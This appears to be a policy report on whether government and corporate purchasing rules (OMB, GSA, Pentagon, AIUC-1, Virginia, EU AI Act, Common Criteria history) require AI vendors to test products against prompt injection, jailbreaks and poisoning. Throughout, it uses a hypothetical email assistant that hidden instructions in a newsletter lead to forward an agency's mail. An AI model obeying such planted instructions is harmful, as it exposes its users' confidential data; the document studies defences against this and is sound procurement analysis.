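The best reply is that most of these costs depend on how officials write the requirement. GSA narrowed its clause after the first round of comments, and PSC's chief executive responded that "GSA listened, and it shows". PSC still asked for a phased timetable, workable terms for open-weight developers and lighter burdens on small businesses. An agency could reserve outside red teaming for products that can do serious damage, as Schoemaker proposes. It could also accept one test of a widely used model from every company that builds on it, so a ten-person vendor would pay only to test its own additions. These changes would make the requirements cheaper to meet, but someone would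 still have to pay the red team, and large vendors would keep some advantage.

Tillipman accepts that the strongest argument for GSA's first draft, a demanding standard clause, is that most agencies lack the skill to negotiate anything better. She would rather build that skill, which is surely right in the long run. Until then, an agency without experts has to choose between a clumsy standard clause and whatever terms the vendor offers.

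### Where the two sides disagree

Few of these critics object to testing AI products against attack. Their dispute with supporters is mainly about whether a purchase requirement will produce useful tests and better products, and it turns on four questions:

1. **Did requirements change vendors' products in other software markets?** Anderson and Fuloria saw vendors collect certificates for products that remained easy to attack. Schoemaker and Tillipman point to federal cloud and accessibility rules, which they think changed what vendors do.
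2. **Can a contract specify resistance to attack?** A lock standard can add bumping to its list once somebody has discovered it. Attackers of language models can invent new wordings every day, so a requirement would have to measure resistance to attacks that nobody has written yet.
3. **Can the buyer trust the tester?** An assessor who depends on the vendor for payment has a reason to be lenient. A government tester does not have that reason, but vendors fear secret criteria and political motives, and many agencies lack the expertise.
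4. **Do AI buyers have enough leverage?** Supporters expect vendors to change their products to keep federal business. The Coalition's members doubt that they can get a large model developer to change even a line of its standard terms, and Tillipman notes that federal contracts bring in only a small fraction of leading AI companies' revenue.

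## What United States federal buyers now require of AI vendors

None of the main federal purchasing rules for AI appears to specify how well a vendor's product must resist attack. Congress named prompt injection and jailbreaks in a defense law but left the Pentagon to work out what vendors must do about them. GSA's standard clause lets the government test a vendor's model and stop using it, but GSA wrote the clause mainly to protect government data and, in its early drafts, to prevent ideological bias.

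Each rule can be assessed by whether it names an attack, requires a test against that attack, sets a passing result, and states what happens to a vendor that fails. A contract would do all four if it allowed at most 1% of an outside red team's hidden instructions to succeed and let the agency cancel if more did.

Civilian agencies work mainly from three texts. M-25-22, OMB's general memorandum on buying AI, dates from April 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a second OMB memorandum numbered M-26-04, addresses ideological bias. GSA's clause 552.239-7001 took effect on October 19, 2026. The Pentagon must carry out sections 1512, 1513 and 1533 of the defense act for fiscal 2026. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies must also follow NSPM-11, the president's June 2026 memorandum.

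| Rule | Names an attack? | Requires a test against attack? | Sets a passing result? | Consequence for the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | Only indirectly, through a 2020 executive order | Encourages realistic demonstrations | Left to the agency | Left to the contract |
| M-26-04 | No | No, and red teaming for bias is optional | No | Termination for refusing to correct violations of the bias principles |
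| GSA clause, March 2026 draft | No | No, but the government may run its own benchmarks | No | Suspension until the vendor fixes the problem |
| GSA clause, final version | None reported | None reported, but the government may run its own assessments | None reported | Suspension at any time |
| Defense act, section 1512 | Prompt injection, jailbreaks, model extraction, model tampering | Left to Pentagon policy | Left to Pentagon policy | None until the policy reaches contracts |
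| Defense act, section 1513 | Adversarial tampering | Left to a Pentagon framework | Left to the framework | Contract terms, through the Pentagon's certification scheme |
| Defense act, section 1533 | Left to a Pentagon framework | Assessment framework due June 2027 | Left to the framework | Left to the framework |
| NSPM-11 | "Adversarial attacks", in a definition | Security testing in general | Left to later guidance | Termination for a repeated pattern of conduct |

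### OMB's memoranda

M-25-22 mostly tells agencies how to plan a purchase. The planning team must identify risks to the nine principles for government AI in a December 2020 executive order. One principle is that agencies should keep their AI resilient against adversarial manipulation. A team buying the email assistant should therefore at least consider whether a hidden instruction could redirect it. But this duty falls on the agency, which could probably meet it with a line in an internal list of risks.

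The memorandum is more useful at the next stage to an agency that wants protection against attacks. OMB "strongly encouraged" performance-based contracting, in which the buyer specifies the result it wants and monitors whether the vendor delivers it. An attack success rate would be a suitable measure in such a contract. OMB also wants demonstrations to reflect the agency's own network, so a vendor might have to show the assistant working with the agency's mail permissions. But an agency that doesn't think of attacks could follow the same advice and measure only how accurately the assistant summarises mail.

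Planners must also decide early whether the purchase is likely to involve "high-impact" AI, which means systems whose output is the main basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect things like civil rights, access to benefits, public safety or sensitive government information. An email assistant might fall outside this definition, because its summaries are rarely the main basis for such a decision. An attacker would care more about what the assistant can read and where it can send that information, so an assistant with access to thousands of inboxes could be a valuable target without counting as high-impact.

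M-26-04 is much firmer, but it concerns bias. It carries out the 2025 executive order against "woke AI" and requires agencies to put two principles into every new solicitation for a large language model. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids them to manipulate answers in favour of an ideology. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05* (2026) followed in May and is addressed mainly to the department's contracting officers.

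Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, user guides, a channel for complaints, and a summary card describing the model, the system or its data. Vought notes that such cards often include identified risks, mitigations and benchmark scores, and some developers also publish results from attacks on their models. M-26-04 doesn't require those results, but a footnote lets agencies use the disclosures more broadly when they compare bids, if the solicitation includes a relevant evaluation factor. An agency could therefore say in the solicitation that it will give points for a low attack success rate, then look for that rate in the card.

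If an agency thinks these documents are not enough, it may ask for more, including red teaming to continuously assess the model and "to protect against incidents of bias in generated output". The email assistant's vendor could answer such a request with a truthful red-teaming report that covers how its model handles questions about abortion and immigration but doesn't mention hidden instructions.

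Under M-26-04, agencies should label the bias terms as material to eligibility and payment, which supports termination for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. They must also give employees a way to report outputs that violate the principles. OMB could apply nearly the same provisions to adversarial attacks by naming prompt injection instead of bias, asking for test results, and letting agencies end the contract if the vendor will not fix serious weaknesses.

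This would also carry over the memorandum's faults. Hickok (2026) criticises it in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies need to amend those contracts only "to the extent practicable", though before they exercise an option to extend. Vought also concedes that a reseller may know little about the model it sells, because what it can find out depends on the developer's willingness to help. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

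### GSA's clause

GSA went further than OMB by giving the government its own right to test. The March 2026 draft already let the government run automated assessments with undisclosed benchmarks and required the contractor to provide tools and interfaces for them. The assessments would cover the system "as deployed and configured for government users", so an agency could test the complete email assistant, including its filters and mail permissions.

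The draft listed bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content" as possible subjects for testing, along with any other factors the government chose. An agency could test for prompt injection under "safety" or under the catch-all. It would still have to build the test itself, and the word "automated" may limit the kinds of test it can run. A program that sends 2,000 stored attacks clearly qualifies, and a model that writes new attacks after each failure probably does too. It is less clear that the right extends to two skilled people who keep rewording a newsletter by hand until the attack works.

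The draft didn't require the vendor to test its product by attacking it. The closest requirement was for "continuous improvement processes" to detect and reduce problems with performance, trustworthiness, bias and prohibited content, including regular comparison of outputs with verified facts. The email assistant's vendor could comply by checking whether the summaries get dates right. The agency could also request documents on the system's risks, presumably including any red-team report, but only if they already existed.

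Most of the nine-page text covered data handling. Contractors had to keep government data separate from other customers' data, watch for unauthorised access, and delete the data when the contract ended. These measures mostly secure servers and would not stop the newsletter attack.

Some provisions would still help an agency after an attack. The draft required AI systems that take intermediate steps to summarise those steps and identify the sources they retrieved. If instructions in a newsletter caused the assistant to forward mail, an investigator might find the newsletter listed as a source and the forwarding listed as a step. The draft also required the contractor to report a confirmed or suspected security incident within 72 hours of discovering it, send daily updates until it had resolved the incident, and keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days.

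The June draft may have made such investigations harder. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes a new list of "eyes off" controls. Contractors would have to prevent their staff from viewing government data and keep audit logs that track the system's activity without recording the data itself. These controls are sensible for privacy, but an engineer who wants to know why the assistant forwarded the mail needs to read the newsletter, which is government data under the clause. The March draft had allowed human review where necessary to respond to an incident. Under the June controls, the agency itself might have had to find the hostile text and give it to the vendor.

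**Notice of changes.** AI products can become easier to attack after the sale. Every version of GSA's clause has partly addressed this by requiring the contractor to tell the government within seven days about changes that materially weaken a model's "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints". Suppose the email assistant's vendor replaces the underlying model and the attack success rate rises from 1% to 5%. If the vendor runs the same attacks before and after the change, it will discover the increase and should report it.

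A vendor that never runs those attacks won't know that anything has changed. In both drafts, the seven days began when the contractor identified the change, so the provision was more burdensome for vendors who tested carefully than for those who didn't. An agency can correct for this by running its own attack benchmark before and after each update. If the assistant does worse on the second run, the agency has evidence that doesn't depend on the vendor's notice.

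The June draft also required 30 days' notice before planned material changes, such as replacing a model, and immediate notice of emergency changes. A month would give an agency time to repeat its tests, but it could also delay repairs. Retraining a model to resist a newly discovered attack is arguably a planned material change, so the vendor would have to wait a month or treat the repair as an emergency. The emergency route seems right for a serious weakness, though the contract should say so.

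GSA issued the final text of its AI contract clause as a class deviation, a change to its own purchasing rules that it can make before formal rulemaking. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), contracting officers could use the clause immediately and add it to existing contracts at their discretion. The clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rule. GSA planned to include it in the November 6 update of the Multiple Award Schedule, its main set of government-wide contracts, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

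The final clause probably covers more products like the email assistant than the June draft did. The draft, like M-25-22, exempted AI inside common commercial products. The final clause expressly includes document and productivity tools that use a language model, if the model is a material feature and government data passes through it. An agency that gets the assistant as part of a larger office suite would therefore probably have to include the clause.

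The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, which matters because the large model developers tend to offer fixed terms. The June draft assigned duties to developers, operators, integrators and service providers according to their roles, but the final version has the contractor pass the clause on only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this in its comments, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

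That rule is reasonable for a clause about data, but it would work poorly for resistance to attack, which depends heavily on how the developer trained the model. If the email assistant's vendor runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the model's developer never handles the agency's mail and has no obligations under the clause.

Will's account of the final text mentions no requirement that vendors test their models against attack or achieve a particular result. The contractor must still supply testing methods on request, but Will reports that these methods are tied to "unbiased AI principles", even though GSA cut the list of principles from the clause. The government keeps the right to assess models for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses. An agency that wants to know how often hidden instructions succeed still has to use this right or write its own requirement into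 the order.

GSA strengthened the government's power to respond to what it finds. The June draft allowed the government to suspend a model until the contractor had dealt with the performance problem. The final clause allows suspension "at any time", so an agency that learns a new attack works against its assistant can switch the assistant off without first proving a breach. The new wording also omits what will end the suspension, which gives the vendor less guidance.

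If the government terminates for cause, the contractor may have to pay the costs of removing the system, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. On a $400,000 order for the email assistant, that would be at most $100,000. Under the March draft, the contractor owed these costs only if it had broken the bias principles, and the amount had to be reasonable but had no fixed cap.

Contractors must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. The clause appears to set no standard for resisting attacks, so a poor result in an attack test would probably not be a violation in itself. A real attack that sends the agency's mail to a stranger might well be one, because the clause protects that mail. Contractors will therefore probably have to report only after an attacker has succeeded.

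### The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies

Section 1512 of the defense act is more specific about attacks than the other texts, and its list covers much of what a red team would try on the email assistant. But a vendor has nothing to comply with until the Pentagon writes the required policy and turns it into contract terms.

Section 1513 calls for a security framework that covers risks to the AI the Pentagon buys, including adversarial tampering, and for the Pentagon to write the framework into contracts through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. Using an existing scheme saves time because contractors and assessors already know it. But the Pentagon designed this scheme to check how contractors protect information on their own networks. An assessor who usually checks whether a company controls access to its servers would need quite different methods to test whether its model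 obeys hidden instructions.

If the Pentagon adds a few AI items to the current checklist, vendors may document how they guard training data and model files. This would help against poisoning and theft but do little to stop the newsletter attack.

Section 1533 could supply the missing methods. It requires the Pentagon to produce a framework by June 2027 for assessing AI models. If the framework includes common attack tests and thresholds, contracting officers could cite them instead of inventing their own. Until then, any contract term based on section 1512 or 1513 will need tests from another source. The Banks and Gillibrand bill places no duty on vendors unless Congress passes it.

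M-26-04 doesn't bind national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. The Pentagon issued its own guidance on truth-seeking and neutrality in October 2026 to address the administration's concerns about bias.

NSPM-11, a White House memorandum dated June 5, 2026, applies to military and intelligence AI and requires "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing and evaluation. It left the details to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which had to prepare baseline security practices and standard testing methods for AI within 120 days, by October 3. A separate policy on governing AI in national security systems was due within 90 days, by September 3.

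Even if officials met the October deadline, vendors may see little of the testing methods. Agencies had to send them to White House officials for review, at suitable classification levels, and publish them only "where appropriate". Secrecy has some value because attackers could also use the published tests. But a company deciding whether to spend money on hardening needs to know roughly what its customer will measure, and a small vendor without cleared staff may not find out.

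NSPM-11 mentions attacks in two other places. It defines AI incident response to include recovery from "adversarial attacks", and it directs agencies to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies. These partnerships may include joint red-team exercises, but because they are voluntary, the developers who join are likely to be those who already take attacks seriously. A vendor that has never tested its product can decline without breaking any rule.

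The sanctions are stronger on paper. To the extent the law allows, agency heads must order the termination of contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This includes contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor, so it could apply to the developer whose model the email assistant uses, as well as the firm that sells the assistant. Since the policies require AI to be robust and secure, a developer that kept supplying easily attacked models could in theory lose its contracts.

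Agencies seem unlikely to use the provision this way often. One vulnerable product is hardly a repeated pattern, and "conduct" more naturally describes a company's repeated refusal to do what the government wants. Agencies can also grant waivers of up to a year when they need the company for national security. A developer with the most capable model would have a good chance of getting a waiver, even if that model were easy to attack.

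Another provision could delay security fixes. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over usage limits, the White House wanted to prevent vendors from interfering with systems the military depends on. NSPM-11 therefore tells agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects against a vendor withdrawing its model during an operation and against an adversary tampering with it. But a vendor that discovers a new prompt injection attack may need to retrain the model or add a filter, and either could count as a material modification. Unless the contract approves urgent security fixes in advance, the vendor may have to leave a known weakness unfixed while it waits for permission.

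## What companies and other governments require of AI vendors

Outside the US federal government, most buyers also concentrate on server security, data handling and bias. Two documents cover attacks on the AI itself much more directly. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents (systems that take actions such as sending email), requires outsiders to attack the product every quarter. A Virginia vendor form names prompt injection and instructs state agencies to request more testing, or not to buy, if the vendor has done too little.

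### How a company reviews a vendor

Suppose a hospital wants to buy the email assistant. Its security team usually starts by sending the vendor a questionnaire about encryption, staff access, backups and past breaches. The vendor fills it in and attaches certificates or audit reports, so the hospital doesn't have to check every answer itself. The hospital's lawyers then turn the important answers into contract terms.

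The hospital could ask about hidden instructions at any of these steps, but its standard questions were probably written for ordinary cloud software. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs warns company lawyers that traditional privacy and security reviews may miss prompt injection and other AI-specific risks.

An article in the National Law Review describes a growing trend of adding AI terms to vendor agreements, much as companies began adding data processing terms a few years earlier. Another National Law Review article recommends terms that let the customer audit the vendor's security practices and require the vendor to report safety incidents and model updates. The hospital should check what "audit" means in such a clause, since a right to inspect the vendor's records may not include a right to test the vendor's assistant by attacking it.

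This is advice from lawyers, and it doesn't show how many companies follow it. Reliable figures are hard to find, and much of the writing about AI certificates comes from firms that sell audits.

### What the certificates cover

The certificate a software buyer is most likely to see is SOC 2, which is technically an accounting firm's report on a vendor's controls. The accountants might check that former employees lose their access promptly and that engineers review changes before release. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Its auditors look for policies, assigned responsibilities and a working process for assessing risks.

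Neither document sets a schedule for attacking the AI, so a vendor could hold both without anyone ever having sent its assistant a hidden instruction. A vendor whose risk process identifies prompt injection as a serious problem might well decide to hire a red team, and an ISO auditor could then check that it followed its plan.

Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) interviewed vendors and local officials for *Disclosure or Marketing?* and found that public agencies also often use SOC 2 and ISO certificates as a rough guide to a vendor's general practices. The researchers saw no comparable certification for how a model behaves.

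AIUC-1 is a standard against which AI vendors can be certified. According to *Security*, an unofficial summary, its first security requirement is quarterly red teaming by a third party against prompt injection, jailbreaks and data poisoning. The newsletter Resilient Cyber, whose author belongs to the consortium behind the standard, describes more than 50 safeguards in six areas and a certificate that lasts a year. JPMorgan, Salesforce and Oracle also belong to the consortium.

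In its guidelines for AI controls, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, calls for annual independent assessments that include adversarial testing "where applicable".

| Standard | What the assessor examines | Repeated attacks on the AI itself? | Who carries them out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The vendor's controls over its systems and data | Not required | Nobody has to |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the organisation manages AI | Only if its own risk process calls for them | Left to the organisation |
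| Cloud Security Alliance guidelines | The AI system and its controls | Yearly, "where applicable" | Assessors independent of the development team |
| AIUC-1 | A particular AI agent | Quarterly | A third party |

AIUC-1 is clearly the best of the four on this point. BSI, a British standards and certification company, sells the part of the AIUC-1 assessment that covers governance, policies and processes, which is separate from the attack tests. The audit firm Schellman describes adversarial testing and safeguards against prompt injection as part of the standard. Neither firm's description includes a maximum attack success rate, so the hospital would need to ask for the test results as well as the certificate.

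It should also ask which version of the assistant the testers attacked, and which model and permissions that version had. If they tested an assistant that could only summarise mail, their results are of little use for judging one that can also forward it. A vendor could also replace the model in the three months between tests.

Some consortium members sell AI agents, and the vendor normally pays for the assessment. The lock makers that Anderson and Fuloria describe also helped write their own standard, which left out an attack that worked. A bank such as JPMorgan could be a useful counterweight, because it buys software from many suppliers and loses money if their products fail.

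### JPMorgan's letter to its suppliers

In April 2025 Patrick Opet, JPMorgan's chief information security officer, warned the bank's suppliers in an open letter that software as a service, which customers use over the internet instead of installing, is "quietly enabling cyber attackers" and weakening the global economic system (quoted in Alger, 2025, *JPMorgan Chase & Co. CISO writes open letter to third-party suppliers*).

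Buckley (2025), in *Infrastructure for Trust*, an article for the trade association techUK, gives the letter a much larger role in AI purchasing. Buckley says JPMorgan now requires suppliers to document their training data, model development, fairness assessments and monitoring. This claim goes well beyond the warning Alger quotes and should be treated with caution. Even if Buckley is right, the list doesn't include tests against attack, so the email assistant's vendor could provide every document without knowing how the assistant responds to hidden instructions.

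The open letter doesn't bind anyone. JPMorgan sets out the controls it wants from suppliers in a separate document, which it revised in December 2025. JPMorgan Chase's *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (2025) lists the changes. No AI vendor appears to have publicly credited the letter with a change to its product. JPMorgan's membership of the AIUC-1 consortium is a more specific sign of interest in attack tests, although joining is much easier than refusing to buy from suppliers without the certificate.

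### Britain and the European Union

The UK government has published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI. ETSI, a European standards body, used the British work as a basis for its own requirements. Slides by Cadzow trace the first ETSI version to the public consultation on the UK code. The first version had 13 principles, divided into 72 trackable items, and covered a system's life from design to retirement, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*.

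ETSI turned this into a full European standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025 (ETSI, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, 2025). It also draws on guidelines from the British and American cyber security agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* lists data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the threats the standard addresses, so the newsletter attack falls within its scope.

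The standard is voluntary as well, but a buyer can make it binding on a vendor by citing it in a contract. A British council buying the email assistant could require compliance with EN 304 223 in one line of its tender, which would save it from writing its own list of threats. The council would still have to decide what proof to demand beyond an attestation.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding law, but it doesn't apply yet. It requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Like NIST's risk framework, it uses "robustness" mainly for errors and faults and treats attacks as a security matter. The security provisions cover poisoned training data, tampered models and inputs designed to cause model errors, but they don't set a maximum attack success rate.

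Vendors had expected to comply from August 2026, but an amending law, which Cooley reports took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the deadline. It is now December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into other products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says one reason for the delay was to give companies access to the technical standards before they had to comply. That is a reasonable concern, since engineers can't easily tell what "appropriate" cybersecurity requires without a standard.

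The law applies to vendors regardless of who their customers are, so it avoids one of Tillipman's main objections to regulating by contract. But like OMB's rules for "high-impact" AI, it classifies systems by use, and an ordinary email assistant probably isn't high-risk, so its vendor could ignore Article 15 even after 2027.

The European Commission (2023) offered public buyers model contract clauses based on the AI Act while the Act was still a proposal. There was one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for all other AI systems. The clauses have since been updated. Buyers choose whether to use them, and the clauses bind the vendor once both parties sign.

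In the 2023 version, the clauses form a schedule that a buyer attaches to a larger agreement. They leave out terms on acceptance, payment and liability, among other things. A buyer would use those terms to require that the assistant withstand red-team testing before acceptance, tie part of the price to the result, and set out who pays if an attack succeeds. A council that attached the schedule to its usual software contract would probably have good language on AI security but no consequences tied to test results.

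Australia also has model AI clauses, which came out in March 2025 and which buyers must tailor to each contract, according to AGS, the Australian government's legal service. The law firm Hogan Lovells says they were written mainly for sellers who use AI while providing a service and for custom-built AI. The government planned separate clauses for software with AI built in, which is how many agencies would get an email assistant.

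There is little public evidence on how many tenders include any of these texts or whether vendors accept them unchanged. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for public buyers, lists several sets of clauses and warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or cause them to fail.

### The GovAI templates

When San José, California, asked vendors about privacy and data use in 2023, they were hesitant to answer. Other governments had the same trouble, so about 50 agencies met that November to form the GovAI Coalition (GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition*). By April 2026 it had more than 3,000 members from over 900 agencies, and San José's council had voted to make it an independent nonprofit (Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit*).

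The GovAI Coalition's best-known template, *FactSheet for AI Systems*, is a questionnaire for vendors. Under "Robustness", vendors are asked how the system handles outliers and whether it learns from decisions that staff have overridden. No question names an attack, so the email assistant's vendor could answer the robustness question satisfactorily by saying that very long messages get a shorter summary.

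Kuehnert and colleagues examined 39 FactSheets that vendors had completed by October 2025. Although the form asks for current performance, 21 reported no results. Eighteen of those named a measure such as accuracy but gave no number. Other vendors gave figures that a buyer couldn't check, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", and none reported a test on a public dataset. One vendor answered the performance question by stating how much time its product saved in writing reports.

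The vendors had understandable reasons. The coalition publishes many FactSheets in a searchable registry, so vendors treat them partly as advertising. They also worry that competitors will get their methods through public records requests. Many vendors build on another company's model and don't know how it was trained.

These reasons would apply even more strongly to attack results. A vendor that won't publish its accuracy is unlikely to publish that one in twenty hidden instructions succeeds, and a detailed report could help attackers. Adding "What is your attack success rate?" to the form would probably produce more blank answers. An agency would do better to ask for the red-team report privately, under whatever confidentiality its public records law allows. Kuehnert and colleagues, who worked with the coalition during the study, recommend using FactSheets to start a conversation and relying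 on audits, pilots or system tests for evaluation.

The coalition also offers a vendor agreement that agencies can attach to contracts. GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) lists ten provisions on subjects including performance, bias, human oversight, incidents and audits. The agreement does not cover cybersecurity, for which the guide refers agencies to a separate example addendum.

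The *AI Supplemental Terms* in a contract from Everett, Washington are an example of what a city can obtain. They bind Govstream, a software vendor, and override conflicting terms elsewhere in the agreement. The terms count "system misuse" and "exposure of sensitive information" as AI incidents, which would include an AI forwarding mail because of a hidden instruction. Govstream must then investigate if asked, and must immediately stop using the AI feature at the city's request. If the city reports a problem, Govstream has 30 days to either fix it and supply evidence or confirm that the feature isn't suitable. These remedies are strong, but they apply only after somebody notices the attack.

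### Two state approaches

Virginia agencies must complete a form, the Commonwealth's *AI Vendor Assessment Plan*, before they buy any AI from an outside supplier. The form has rows for adversarial inputs, prompt injection, data poisoning, model extraction and two attacks that reveal training data. For each attack, the agency records whether the vendor tested for it, whether anyone at the agency reviewed the results, and whether the vendor fixed the problems it found.

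High-risk systems require red teaming, and the agency must note when it last took place and whether the vendor or an outside firm did it. The contract provisions required by the form include continued testing and a right to independent tests. An agency can reject a product that does not meet these requirements. They are more specific than those in any of the main federal texts.

The form still has no passing score for attacks. Its section on attacks lacks the columns that the bias section has for a threshold and for whether the product meets it. Two agencies could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same assistant with the same 5% attack success rate. The form also can't show how carefully agencies fill it in.

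California has so far concentrated on misuse. The state's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), signed on March 30, gave officials 120 days to recommend new certifications in which vendors would attest to and explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. The order doesn't mention attack tests, although a jailbreak is an obvious way to get past a safeguard against illegal content. According to the law firm Akin's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), the order lacks the force of law and doesn't direct agencies to reopen existing contracts.

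### AI that arrives without a tender

These forms and clauses have an effect only if buyers use them. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024, and concluded that cities get most of their AI without a competitive tender. The study gives no percentage, so "most" is the researchers' judgement from the interviews. They found participants through personal contacts, mostly in larger cities.

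City employees can buy cheap subscriptions with a city purchasing card, sign up for free tools or accept donated software. A city can also "piggyback" on a contract that another government has already negotiated, often without adding its own terms. One city's generative AI pilot cost $5. In some cities, the IT department could find out about small purchases only after they were made.

These spending limits work poorly for AI because cities set them on the theory that expensive purchases carry more risk. An email assistant that costs $20 a month can read as many confidential messages as one bought through a $400,000 tender. The cheaper one would probably come with the vendor's standard terms and no FactSheet.

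AI can also appear in software a city already owns. Several employees told Johnson and colleagues that they had struggled to switch off new AI features in products their cities depended on. California's contract terms require a contractor to notify the state in writing if it supplies generative AI that it hasn't previously reported, and to complete a disclosure form (California Department of General Services). This at least gives the state a chance to ask about attacks before employees start using the feature.

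Even during a full tender, a city may not be able to run a useful test. Johnson and colleagues found that cities had to sign a contract before they could use systems behind a vendor's paywall. In that case, a city can't test how an email assistant handles hostile newsletters until it has bought the assistant, unless it negotiates a trial or makes the contract conditional on the test results.

Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review that could also cover free and low-cost tools. How well this worked depended on the reviewers' authority. One city's policy required the reviewers' approval. When a vendor told an IT director there that basic performance information was "proprietary", she rejected the product. Elsewhere, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

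## Common Criteria and its predecessor: did certification change products?

The US government has asked vendors to submit software for security evaluation since the early 1980s, first under a Defense Department standard called the Orange Book and later under the international Common Criteria. There is fairly good evidence that vendors responded by adding security features, and some evidence that they developed their software more carefully. It is much harder to show that certified products have fewer flaws that an attacker can exploit, which is the outcome closest to adversarial robustness.

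### The Orange Book

In 1970 a panel of experts told the Pentagon that no computer of the time could safely hold classified data while people without clearance used the same machine. The Pentagon first paid contractors to build one that could. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how the Pentagon decided in the late 1970s to instead write criteria that commercial vendors could meet with their ordinary products. Lipner reviewed those criteria before publication and later created Microsoft's programme for secure software development.

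The Orange Book came out in August 1983, and NIST (1985) dates the final version to December 1985. Its seven classes ran from D, for unevaluated products, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. A C2 system had to identify each user, keep a log of security events, control who could open which files, and stop one user from recovering data that another had deleted. From B1 upward, the system also had to label files by classification and prevent anyone, even a file's owner, from passing secret contents to a person without clearance. A1 required a formally verified design.

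Officials expected vendors to get their existing products through C2, add labels to reach B1, and then build the B2 to A1 systems that the Pentagon really wanted. By 1990 evaluators had finished 12 C2 evaluations, but only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security evaluation that year because too few customers wanted the product. IBM built a B2 system for the PC and then gave it to a consulting firm instead of continuing to sell it.

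Government agencies had asked for such systems but bought few of them, and commercial customers had no use for the labels. In a Navy experiment with military messages, a system that followed the labelling rules was almost unusable for email. Developers could make such systems practical by adding exceptions, but the exceptions undermined the mathematical model that was supposed to make the systems secure.

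In July 1987 NTISSC, a federal committee on information security, set a more modest target. Its *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection* gave agencies and their contractors five years to bring shared systems with classified or sensitive data up to C2, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Agencies could grant exceptions if the changes would cost too much or delay operations.

Vendors responded, though a little late. Lipner counts four completed evaluations across all classes in 1990 and 17 in 1994. Most major vendors submitted their standard operating systems, so agencies would have found it hard to buy one that had not gone through a C2 evaluation. The features C2 required are common today, and Lipner considers this the best argument that the scheme worked, though he leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway.

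One case from 1984 suggests that vendors would have left out some security features without certification. IBM's security product RACF was a candidate for a C2 rating but received only the lower C1, apparently because it didn't stop new files from containing data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this protection would slow the system down too much. A competing product, ACF2, included it and got C2.

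The scheme had less effect on how vendors developed software. Evaluators demanded detailed design documents even at C2, where the Orange Book asked for little. Vendors hired people to write these documents for the evaluators, but developers didn't use them as a guide. Lipner concludes that the scheme did more harm than good, partly because the government was too small a customer to change how vendors built their products. Vendors would add a feature to an existing operating system to keep federal sales, but they wouldn't redesign the system for agencies that then bought something else.

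### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

European countries had their own criteria, so a vendor that sold on both sides of the Atlantic had to pay for two evaluations. Governments replaced both sets with the Common Criteria around 1999. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, explains the process from the viewpoint of an evaluator at a US laboratory between 2019 and 2021.

To get a certificate, the email assistant's vendor would first look for a protection profile, a standard set of security requirements for one type of product. It would then write a security target, which lists the parts of the assistant to be examined, their security functions, and what the vendor assumes about the assistant's surroundings. The laboratory checks the product only against this document. If the security target leaves out the calendar connection, the certificate doesn't cover it, even if every customer uses it.

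In the original version of the scheme, the vendor also chooses an evaluation assurance level from EAL1 to EAL7. The level describes how thoroughly the laboratory checks the claims in the security target, so a product can earn a high level even if those claims are weak.

The vendor hires a licensed laboratory, which sets up the product according to the vendor's instructions and tests it. For the vulnerability analysis, the laboratory also searches public sources for known flaws, works out which might affect the product, and tries the resulting attacks. How hard it tries depends on the assumed attacker. At the basic grade, this is someone with limited time, ordinary equipment and public knowledge.

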